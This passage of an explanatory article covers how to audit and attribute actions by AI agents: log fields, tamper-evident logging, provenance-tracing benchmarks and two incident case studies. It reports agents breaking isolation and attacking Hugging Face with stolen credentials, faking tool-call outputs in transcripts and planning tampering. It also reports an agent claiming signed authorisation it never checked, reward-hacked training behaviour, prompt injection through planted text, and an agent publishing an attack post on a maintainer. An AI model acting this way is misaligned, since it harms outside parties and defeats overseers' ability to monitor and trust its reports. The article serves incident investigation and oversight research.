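    "target": "crm.example.com",
    "operation": "delete_record",
    "record_id": "20811"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "crm-agent-07", "dedupe-agent-02"]
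}
```

The prompt record, `int-001`, shows who asked for the deletion, and `act-148` shows who carried it out. To find out who authorised it, the investigator needs `auth-001`, which shows Alice's approval, and `del-001`, which shows how the permission reached the sub-agent. The investigator can also replay the transitions to work out what the agents were allowed to do at 09:05:12, even if somebody withdrew the permission at noon. None of these four entries has a field for who chose record 20811.

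The draft's sample action record includes the operation but has no field for its arguments, so the `record_id` above is an addition.

All four records share a trace identifier, and `parent_id` links a record to an earlier one. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the parent of an action record as the interaction that "motivated the action", but the field can't show that, because a program fills it in by copying an identifier. If the agent deleted record 20811 because of a sentence planted in the customer's notes, `act-148` would still have Alice's prompt as its parent. A badly written host could also record the wrong parent without any attacker. If it always copied the identifier of the latest message, and Alice typed "when is my next meeting?" at 09:05, every later deletion would have that question as its parent.

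The record can name only one parent event, and the prompt and the approval are both plausible, so even a careful programmer has to choose between them. An investigator can use this reference to find the request that probably led to a deletion, but she needs other evidence to show that it did.

The links also depend on each program passing the identifiers on, for example in the header of a web request, because no central system matches the records. If even one service drops them, it leaves a gap. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with an operator who colludes with everyone else involved.

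### Five conditions, and one missing field

Linked records can still contain too little information for an auditor to reach a verdict. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues derive five conditions by asking what a log must supply for each part of that verdict.

| Condition | Auditor's question | How a log of Alice's clean-up could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It has 412 deletions but no record numbers |
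| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the approval and the handover to the sub-agent |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the sub-agent but not the assistant or Alice |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator could have edited it |

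Each condition can fail while the other four appear to hold. The other four depend on the last, because even a complete log is of little use if somebody may have rewritten it.

Nian and colleagues also define measures for each condition, and the two for action recoverability show why an operator shouldn't rely on a single score. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that have an entry. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that each entry contains. Suppose reconstructing a deletion takes four fields: the operation, the record number, the time and the result. A log that has an entry for every deletion but omits the record numbers would have 100% coverage and 75% fidelity. Despite these scores, nobody could use the log to find out which customer records the agent had deleted. Fidelity counts all fields equally, so the operator should check which ones are missing as well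 as how many.

For policy checkability, they consider rules that a program can check, such as "the agent may delete a record only after the user has approved the deletion". Checking a log against such a rule has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log can't settle the question. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥, for "undecidable". Let F be the set of fields that the rule requires and L the log. Their proposition is then:

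> If some field in F is absent from every entry in L that could help decide the rule, the result is ⊥.

For Alice's clean-up, F contains the operation, the record number, the time of the deletion, the list of approved records and the time of the approval. Suppose the log has the first three for all 412 deletions, along with thousands of searches, but nothing about approvals. It is then equally consistent with Alice approving the list at 09:04 and with the agent never asking her, and ten million more entries of the same kind wouldn't change that. The operator needed to add one more field, for approvals, to the log's format before the clean-up began.

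The approval field has to be present even when nobody approved anything. If the system writes an approval entry only after a click, a missing entry could mean that the agent never asked or that the recording failed. An explicit `"approval": "none"` lets the auditor conclude that the agent broke the rule requiring approval. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem with whole phases of a task and suggest marking the start and end of each phase, though they consider the problem open.

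The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and the paper itself calls it "not a deep result". It also applies only to fields without which no verdict is possible. If the company's rule also banned deletions at night, an auditor could tell that a deletion at three in the morning broke the rule even if the log had no approval field.

A bigger limit is that the framework covers only rules a program can check. The rule "delete only real duplicates" requires judgement about customers. A log could therefore meet all five conditions and show that the agent complied with every checkable rule, even if the agent had deleted nine customers who weren't duplicates.

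Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a system with the framework. As indirect evidence that it is needed, they cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Unchecked input makes an action record harder to trust, but the scan doesn't show which fields those projects log.

### The fields an investigator needs

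Taken together, the record types, the five conditions and the hard cases of requested and chosen actions point to these fields:

| Field | Question it answers | Consequence if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the request, and whether a person or an agent wrote it | Who asked, and for what? | Nobody can compare the action with the request |
| Standing instructions in force, with author and version | Did an earlier rule call for the action? | A manager's rule looks like the agent's choice |
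| Outside text the agent read before acting | Could a third party have prompted it? | An injection looks like a bad choice by the agent |
| Agent's identity, down to the running copy | Who carried it out? | Alice's agent and Ben's look the same |
| Model and configuration version | Which system made the choice? | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the mistake |
| Tools available to the agent | Did it have a safer option? | The operator's choice of tools looks like the agent's choice of method |
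| Tool call with all arguments, and its result | What happened? | The investigator can count actions but not reconstruct them |
| Blocked and retried attempts | Did the agent get round a control? | A workaround looks like a clean run |
| Approval, with what the person saw, or an explicit "none" | Did anyone agree to this action? | Compliance with an approval rule is undecidable |
| Permissions in force at the time | Who authorised it? | Only today's permissions are visible |
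| Trace identifier and parent reference | Which records belong together? | The investigator has to match them by time |
| Author of the record | Whose account is this? | The model's claim about an action looks like an observation of it |
| Hash or signature | Has anyone changed the record? | Nobody can rule out a later edit |

Many programs log only successful actions, so blocked attempts can go unrecorded. If the database refused to delete record 20811 because the customer had an open order, and the agent then cancelled the order and retried the deletion successfully, the log would show only the cancellation and the deletion, and both would look routine.

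Model and configuration versions matter because an assistant's behaviour can change even when the request doesn't. If Alice typed the same five words in September and the assistant merged the duplicates, a new model or a rewritten operator's instruction might explain why it deleted them in October, but the product's name wouldn't show either change.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that could hold many of these fields, and Kühlewind and Birkholz treat it as the main candidate for interaction records. The first version expired on 29 August 2026, and a second followed two days later. The first version has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's reasoning where the developer exposes it, and system events such as a change of permissions. It requires the names of the model and its provider, and the arguments of every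 tool call. The text of a message is optional, however, so a file could follow the format and still omit Alice's prompt.

The format also gives a message the type `user` whether it comes from a person or from another agent further up the chain. In the sub-agent's record, the `user` message might be "delete these 412 duplicates", written by `crm-agent-07`. An investigator who took the label literally would think that Alice had called record 20811 a duplicate. The first row of the table therefore includes who wrote the request as well as what it was.

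### The agent, its runtime or the receiving service

The language model, the ordinary program that runs it (its runtime), or the service that receives the tool call could write most of these fields. Entrabot, the Microsoft agent that can have its own user account, lets us compare the first two.

Entrabot's model is instructed to call a tool named `audit_log` before doing anything on the user's behalf. The model fills in the action, the object, the outcome and any notes. For file operations, ordinary code also writes entries without involving the model. The code writes `pending` before the operation starts and `success` or `failure` once it ends, with details of any error.

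The model's entries are much weaker evidence. A model can fail to make one, and an attacker who plants text instructing it to delete a record could also instruct it to skip the log or describe the deletion as routine. A simpler problem is that the tool's default outcome is `success`, even though the model is supposed to make the entry before it acts. A model that follows this instruction and keeps the default will record a deletion as successful before attempting it, and the entry will be false if the database then refuses the deletion.

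Microsoft's security instructions for Entrabot forbid an action from going ahead if its log entry fails. The logging function doesn't enforce this, so each tool's code has to stop the action itself. Microsoft offers the file code as the pattern to copy. If a tool lacks that check, the rule depends on the model following it.

A model's entry can still be useful because it may contain a reason for the action. The investigator could use a note such as "same name and postcode as 20794" to decide where to look, but she should check it against the search results before relying on it. The IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of slides on the conversation format, warns that an agent's visible reasoning can differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

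The runtime is a better source for what the model tried to do. It has the prompt, the exact arguments and the blocked attempts, and planted text can't stop it from making an entry. But it records only the calls that pass through it. The operator also controls it, so its log isn't neutral evidence if Alice's company is trying to show that its assistant wasn't at fault.

The customer database can provide the best evidence of what was deleted, because it received the request and carried it out. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record the request as they received it, without relying on the agent's description. Their draft is less clear about who should write action records. One passage assigns them to the agent, and another to the point where the action took effect. For a deletion, a record made where the action took effect is stronger evidence. But the database can't record what Alice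 asked the agent to do, because it never received her prompt.

An investigator can learn more by comparing the accounts than from any one of them alone. If the model's summary reports 412 deletions, the runtime recorded 412 calls, and the database recorded 430 deletions under the agent's name, then 18 deletions either bypassed the runtime or came from another program using the agent's credential. If the database recorded only 409, three calls failed and the model's summary is wrong.

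Kühlewind and Birkholz also propose that a separate auditing service collect and sign the records. They argue that an agent recording itself can produce "useful telemetry" but can't prove anything to an outsider. Their September version adds an option that needs fewer resources, in which each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This requires more trust in each operator than an independent service would. But the airline and the booking agency would hold copies of each other's records, so neither could rewrite its own without creating a mismatch.

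### A test of recording in the runtime

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source program that checks and records an agent's tool calls. Aegis intercepts each call before it runs, extracts all the text in its arguments, and compares that text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands hidden in a database query. It then applies the operator's rules and either allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A call can be held for up to five minutes, during which the agent can do nothing else. Aegis records each decision in a signed log.

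Aegis added little delay. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds longer. At the median, the delays for Alice's 412 deletions would add up to about 3.4 seconds.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues assembled those attacks from known techniques, and Aegis looks for known patterns. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries containing the word "OR". At that rate, an agent making 10,000 calls a day would produce about 120 false alarms, though the real number would depend heavily on how often it wrote such queries.

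None of these tests measured whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the log. Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's three designers, assessed that separately. They credit Aegis with recording each call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision, and with keeping approvals and blocked calls as distinct events. Its record of responsibility is only partial, because it identifies the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them. For record 20811, it might name only `dedupe-agent-02`, and the investigator would still have to find the assistant and Alice.

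A program in Aegis's position can't easily get the missing information about earlier agents on its own, because that information is in other programs, possibly from other developers. Capturing it without a common event format is an open problem, according to Nian and colleagues. A trace identifier passed along with the task would help if every program in the chain kept it.

Aegis might not have saved the nine customers either. The argument `20811` doesn't look like an attack, so unless the operator had a rule about deletions or Aegis treated the tool's name as risky, Aegis would have allowed the mistaken call and kept a good record of it. It would not record a deletion that reached the database without passing through Aegis.

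### Detecting later changes to the log

A good entry is useful to Alice only if nobody can alter it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues divide protection into four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection, so anyone with access can edit an entry without detection.
- Level 1 is append-only. The system accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2 uses a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint that depends on the entry before it.
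- Level 3 adds digital signatures, so an outsider can verify the log without trusting the system that produced it.

Entrabot's log is a plain file in the home folder of the account that runs it. Microsoft describes no hashes or signatures for it, which would put it at level 0.

A toy version of a hash chain shows how level 2 works. Take the previous hash, multiply it by 3, add the number of the deleted record and keep the last three digits, starting from 0:

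| Deleted record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 31507 | 3 × 0 + 31507 = 31507 | 507 |
| 20811 | 3 × 507 + 20811 = 22332 | 332 |
| 44120 | 3 × 332 + 44120 = 45116 | 116 |

If somebody later changes 20811 to 20812, the second hash should be 333 and the third should be 119. An auditor who repeats the calculation will find that the stored values don't match. Changes are easy to hide with this formula, since 21811 would also give 332. Aegis uses SHA-256, a standard function, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

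Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every hash from that point on. The altered log would then be consistent, but it would end in 119 instead of 116. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash from somewhere the forger couldn't reach. The auditor could also use that copy to detect whether someone had cut entries off the end of the log, which the chain alone can't show.

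A signature stops a forger who lacks the signing key, but the company that holds the key can still sign a new version. If entries are signed one at a time, somebody could also remove a whole entry and every remaining signature would still be valid. Aegis avoids this by also linking the signed entries in a hash chain. For important records, Kühlewind and Birkholz add a transparency log, an append-only register that ideally belongs to someone other than the company. The log issues a receipt for each record, so the company can't later deny that the record existed or what it contained.

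It also matters when the log is protected. Suppose the company kept its log at level 0 and signed it on Wednesday, when the investigator arrived. Nian and colleagues point out that such a signature covers only the period after signing. It could not show that the entries had stayed the same since Monday morning.

Even level 3 protects entries only as they were written. A signature would preserve the false entry "duplicate removed" for record 20811 just as well as a true one.

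### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

Alice's five words reveal little about anyone, but the host also sends the model the rest of the conversation, and the search results contain customers' names, addresses and messages. A log that keeps all of this duplicates customer data and also records Alice's questions and half-finished thoughts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible. They list possible remedies, such as redaction and access controls, but don't show which would leave enough evidence for an audit.

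Storing the text separately, as OpenTelemetry recommends for traces, is a partial answer. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the register hold only a hash of the conversation, which an auditor could later check against the text the company kept. They also recommend that action records refer to tool output by hash.

A short, predictable prompt or a record number can be guessed from its plain hash. A five-digit record number has only 100,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it and to keep that value with the text. Anyone who sees only the hash then can't test guesses against it.

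The company may also have to delete the text, for example because its retention period has ended. The hash would still prove that some prompt existed at 09:00, but the investigator could no longer read what Alice had asked for, because a hash can be used to detect changes to a prompt but not to recover its text.

The identifiers that connect the records also reveal information. The list of agents raises the same privacy problem as a chain of actors in a token, and a trace identifier that travels from Alice's company to a supplier lets the supplier see which requests belong to the same task. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier where it doesn't need to match records itself, or encrypting the identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. In the May version, they also proposed replacing the list of agents with a meaningless code at the company's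 boundary, with the company keeping the key. Receipts from a transparency log still show that something happened at a certain time, even when the content is only a hash.

Some operators could store less by keeping full text only where it is likely to matter. When the agent first requests an irreversible tool such as `delete_record`, the host still has the whole conversation, so it could save the text then and keep only hashes for all other sessions. Alice's clean-up would leave a full record, while her questions about meeting rooms would leave only hashes. This would fail if the harm came from an action the operator hadn't thought to include as a trigger, such as an agent copying a customer's address into an ordinary-looking summary.

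## Tracing an action to its source when the logs exist

Even if Alice's company had kept a complete and protected log of the clean-up, the investigator would still have to look through thousands of searches, results and tool calls to find the entry that led the agent to delete record 20811. Researchers have measured how well software can find such entries, using sessions for which they already know the answer.

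### Test questions with known answers

Liu and colleagues took the 1,396 questions in their test set from simulated sessions in two existing benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo. In τ²-bench, an agent serves customers under a company's written policy. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 in 1,141 of the questions and on Qwen3.5-9B in the other 255. For GPT-4.1, the median history had 23 steps, and the median number of irrelevant steps was 19.

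Each question is about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value the agent used, an earlier failure that led to the action, or the material behind an unsafe action.

A company that rents a model over the internet can't inspect its internals, so the system that Liu and colleagues built never consults the model that acted. Three small open models read the session instead. If the investigator asks where the number 20811 came from, the system gives each small model two options. One is the real action, "delete record 20811", and the other is an alternative that leaves out the detail in question, such as going ahead without settling on a record number. The system then calculates how sensitive the model's preference for the real action is to each word in the session. It also measures how close each word is in meaning to the question. A word's score is:

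```
w = a × exp(R / τ)
```

Here *a* is the sensitivity, *R* is the closeness to the question, and τ is a setting that controls how much closeness counts. With τ at 0.1, a word with a sensitivity of 1 and a closeness of 0.3 scores about 20, while a word with a sensitivity of 5 and a closeness of 0.1 scores about 14. With τ at 1, the first word would score about 1.3 and the second about 5.5. Liu and colleagues chose τ for each small model using 100 practice questions.

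The system ranks each step by adding up the scores of its words and dividing by the square root of the number of words, which reduces the advantage of long steps. If all three small models rank the same step first, the system selects that step. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses from their top-ranked steps.

On 1,041 questions that played no part in the tuning, the system named the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger commercial models that Liu and colleagues tried, managed 60.4% when they gave it the whole session and the question. That is a difference of 42 questions, and stronger models have since come out. The results for each type of question are more useful to an investigator than the overall score:

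| Type of question | What Alice's investigator might ask | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | Which rule governed the deletion? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | Where did the number 20811 come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Earlier failure | Which earlier error led to the deletion? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | Did planted text lead to it? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

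Claude often answered policy questions by pointing to a general description of what the agent could do, while the smaller models found the specific clause. The smaller models did much worse on questions about where a value came from. In 73.3% of their errors on those questions, they picked a later mention of the value instead of its first appearance. In one session, an agent found a customer's postcode in an old order at step 12 and reused it at step 17, and the system named step 17 as the source. For a number that the agent copied exactly, such as 20811, a plain text search for its first appearance might do better than either system, but it wouldn't help with a value the agent had calculated, such as a refund total.

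The high scores on unsafe behaviour may partly reflect how easy AgentDojo's planted instructions are to spot, since all the questions about unsafe behaviour came from AgentDojo and all the others came from τ²-bench.

### What the error rate means for an inquiry

If the investigator asked one question about each of the nine mistakes, and the overall rate applied, she should expect about three wrong answers. She couldn't reliably identify them by checking whether the three small models agreed. For questions about the origin of a value, Liu and colleagues tried sending the unanimous cases to the fourth model too, instead of accepting the small models' answer. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 45.1%, so a fair number of the unanimous answers had been wrong.

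With that error rate, the company shouldn't discipline Alice or rewrite a rule because of one answer. The ranking is more useful for deciding what to read first. The best of the small models put the right source among its top five steps for 87% of the questions, so the investigator could often start with five steps instead of 23. Liu and colleagues say the results should support human judgement, not replace it.

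An investigator should name the value she is tracing, asking "Where did 20811 come from?" rather than "Where did the agent get its information?" In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the session and the action the same and changed only the question. They scored each ranking of possible sources by the position of the right one, giving 1 for first place, a half for second and a third for third. The average score was 0.515 when the question named the value under investigation, and 0.228 when it asked only which step had established the action's values.

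The method measures which parts of the visible history fit the action and the question, but it doesn't observe what caused the action inside the model. One result shows how far the sources it finds can be from that cause. On the sessions in which Qwen3.5-9B was the agent, some other models were worse than Qwen3.5-9B at predicting its actions but better at finding their sources.

This matters most for choices the agent made itself. Every question in the test set has a source somewhere in the session, and the system always returns one. If Alice's agent devised its name-and-postcode rule without writing it down, no log entry would be the correct source. The system would still return one, perhaps a search result that happened to show names and postcodes, and the agent's choice would appear to have come from the data.

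Two other benchmarks suggest that locating a failure is even harder. One of them, *Who&When* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a method can identify which agent in a group caused a task to fail, and at which step. On the algorithm-generated examples, the published methods that Liu and colleagues compared found the exact step in 13.5% to 16.6% of cases, below the 19.1% expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues' own system reached 23.8%. On the hand-crafted examples, their system found the right agent 58.6% of the time but the right step only 15.5% of the time. An investigator using such a tool could have some confidence in the agent it identifies, but very little in the step.

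*ATBench*, by Li and colleagues (2026), tests whether a system can identify where the risk in a session came from. Liu and colleagues' system was right in 39.4% of cases without adjustment and in 42.9% after a change to how it framed the alternative action. A model trained for the benchmark was right in about 47%.

### An attack that nobody asked for

Investigators of a real incident have no known correct answer to check their conclusions against, and competent investigators can interpret the same records differently. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is unusually well documented because Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts, and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' transcripts.

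According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and there was no outside user.

The outside review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that the agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents did as "misaligned with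 the goals of their assigned tasks".

The label "outside or against the request" therefore fits easily. It is harder to establish which agents chose to attack Hugging Face, and why.

METR worked from two sets of records. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised inside an OpenAI system for storing software packages. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

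The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. To estimate how complete its transcripts were, METR also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

With both sets of records, METR could follow an idea from one agent to another. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others about getting access. A day later, an agent called 38148c took up the search and posted working credentials. METR thinks another agent, MARB051, had given 38148c this job, but infers this from a line in 38148c's reasoning about reporting back. On 11 July, 38148c got data out of Hugging Face's servers, a second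 agent repeated the result, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in.

The two reports don't agree on every detail of this. METR writes that 38148c found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

An investigator can trace the idea for the attack to one agent's note about a dataset. But that note asked for access to a file, and the attack developed from what later agents did with the replies. Many of those agents were also responding to one another. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that started with a single coordinating agent, and it notes that agents may have treated messages assigning such work as instructions. Delegation tokens would not have recorded these assignments, because none of the agents had authority over the others to pass on.

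The messages didn't fully determine what an agent did, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a LessWrong discussion of the review, quotes the case of an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. If one agent could read the board and refuse, another agent's participation was at least partly its own choice, although the agents may not all have seen the same messages.

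Approvals between the agents had the same weaknesses as approvals by people. One agent announced a high-stakes step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. None did, so it went ahead and noted that there had been no veto. Another agent ran a script because the order for it appeared to be signed. It didn't check the signature, but later reported acting on signed authorisation. Someone who read only the messages would think both steps had more support than they did.

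### The agents' reasoning as evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI describe the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to take the solutions instead of solving the challenge. Hugging Face had good reason to think so, because the agents searched for material about the test and downloaded private files from a similar one.

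METR reached a different conclusion after reading the chains of thought. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little use for an answer key. But they held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a program to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

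The program did not exist, and OpenAI wasn't checking the transcripts in this way. METR believes the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. Nobody could have worked out the reason for the attack from a list of actions, because it makes sense only given the agents' mistaken assumption, which they had written down in their chains of thought.

METR's explanation also fits some agents better than others. The coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to those running the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. With about 700 participants, asking about "the motive for the attack" may be too broad. An investigator would do better to ask what a particular agent had written before a particular step.

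An investigator can give an agent's chain of thought some weight, partly because the agents in METR's data wrote things that counted against them. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts and openly discussed it while planning it. As with a human suspect, an admission is generally better evidence than an excuse. METR also notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If a developer did reward models for acceptable-looking reasoning, an investigator would have less reason to believe that reasoning.

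An agent can be wrong about its own part in events. The agent that started the board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. The board's records show that the others had found that agent's messages and copied the method. An investigator who relied on the agent's account would have missed that it started the messaging.

An agent's reasoning and the timeline can sometimes show whether it came up with an idea itself or copied it. METR found that one agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, and another did the same about five hours later. In its reasoning, the second agent mentioned having too many messages at the top level and considered introducing a new convention, so METR thinks it came up with the idea independently. A later agent wrote that it would use "this new convention" just after looking at somebody else's mailbox. The three actions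 look almost identical in a log, but the evidence of copying is much stronger for the last agent than for the second.

The reasoning METR read was often terse, and the published review marks phrases whose meaning METR couldn't determine. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, so readers have to rely on METR's paraphrases for the rest.

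The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, analyse them, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. METR says its analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often sided with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

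None of this tests whether the written reasons caused the model's actions. An agent may write that it wants to help its peers, and then help them, while a habit from its training produces both the sentence and the action. To test for this, researchers would have to change something and rerun the agent. METR couldn't do that with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

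### When the agent can alter its own transcript

The runtime's log is better evidence than the model's own entries only as long as the agent can't interfere with the runtime.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had faked tool calls. One transcript recorded a command that never ran. The command should have printed "REAL", but the output shown was "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had run something else. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the steps agents took to prepare them remained visible in the transcripts. METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases.

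OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR describes altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. They may be referring to different logs, but neither report explains the difference, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

Investigators should compare a transcript with a record that the agent couldn't edit. If Alice's agent had faked a search, the customer database would have no matching query. METR made a similar comparison when it traced messages on the board back to the transcripts, though it couldn't rule out that agents had also edited the board.

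### What each company could see

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its own AI-assisted detection found it. The company's later reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July.

Hugging Face reconstructed the agent's actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated computer it had used during the attack. Most victims would have less detail. A company with only its own server logs would have known much less about what happened before each request reached it.

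| Question | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's records, as METR read them |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | "An autonomous AI agent", driven by several OpenAI models | About 700 agents, some 95% of them running on one research model |
| What had people asked for? | A security test, whose solutions the agent wanted | The exact instructions, which allowed only one approach |
| Why Hugging Face? | To steal test solutions | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked |
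| How did the agents divide the work? | Thousands of small automated decisions | Named coordinators, with assignments and vetoes |

Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as quoted by skybrian, refers to "an autonomous AI agent". That description is reasonable from the outside, where requests from 700 cooperating agents can look like the work of one. But it would mislead anyone trying to learn who decided what, because it treats the agent that found the credentials, the ones that used them and the one that had first asked about the dataset as a single agent.

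OpenAI had the transcripts of the attack from the start, but didn't connect them with Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI had led its staff to an outside account where agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could connect the two sides from its own records alone, but they could once they compared account names and credentials.

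Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single login for the software store. As with the service account in Alice's company, that login alone couldn't show which agent had done what.

### Causes the transcripts could not show

OpenAI also looked for causes where Hugging Face had no access, starting with the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This strongly suggests that unsolvable tasks led agents to the board, although working time may also explain the pattern. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, and an agent with an impossible task would presumably work for longer.

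OpenAI then reviewed the research model's earlier training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour and serious unauthorised communication between agents both increased during one of the model's training runs. Someone reading a transcript from July could see an agent probing its surroundings, but could not tell from the transcript that earlier rewards had encouraged the habit.

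People made some of the relevant choices. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Its report says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Those decisions helped make the attack possible, and an investigator reading only the agents' transcripts would not have found them.

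After the incident, OpenAI also gave models the same kind of test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. With these in place, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is better evidence of a cause than any transcript, because OpenAI changed the conditions and observed a different result. It suggests that OpenAI's original test setup contributed a great deal to the incident. But the results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models.

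METR's review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would want an investigation of that question to include searches of the training data for similar incidents and experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Only the developer can provide the access this requires. OpenAI set the dates for the July review, agreed its seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the review's conclusions beyond what the review notes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion still called the terms too restrictive and suggested that the law should require companies to allow outside investigations of serious incidents.

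Alice's investigator could run a smaller experiment without access to training data. She could restore a copy of the customer database and give the agent the original prompt 20 times, then 20 more times with an added instruction to merge duplicates. If the agent deleted records in 19 of the first 20 runs and in only 1 of the second 20, the lack of that instruction would be a likely cause of the deletions. She could run this experiment only if she had the full text that the host sent to the model on the morning of the clean-up and the developer still offered the same version of the model.

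## Working out who decided when the logs are missing

An outsider can't rerun an agent's work as Alice's investigator could, because the agent's instructions and conversation are on somebody else's computer. Scott Shambaugh was in this position in February 2026. He helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, and had rejected a code change submitted by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. He saw it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

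Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. At first he didn't know who ran the agent, and his only evidence was its public posts, comments and GitHub activity.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on a schedule, and had its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

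The agent's main task was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues, and to blog frequently. These standing instructions covered answering a rejection and publishing a post. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

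The operator said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent told them about the bad reaction, they replied only, "you should act more professional".

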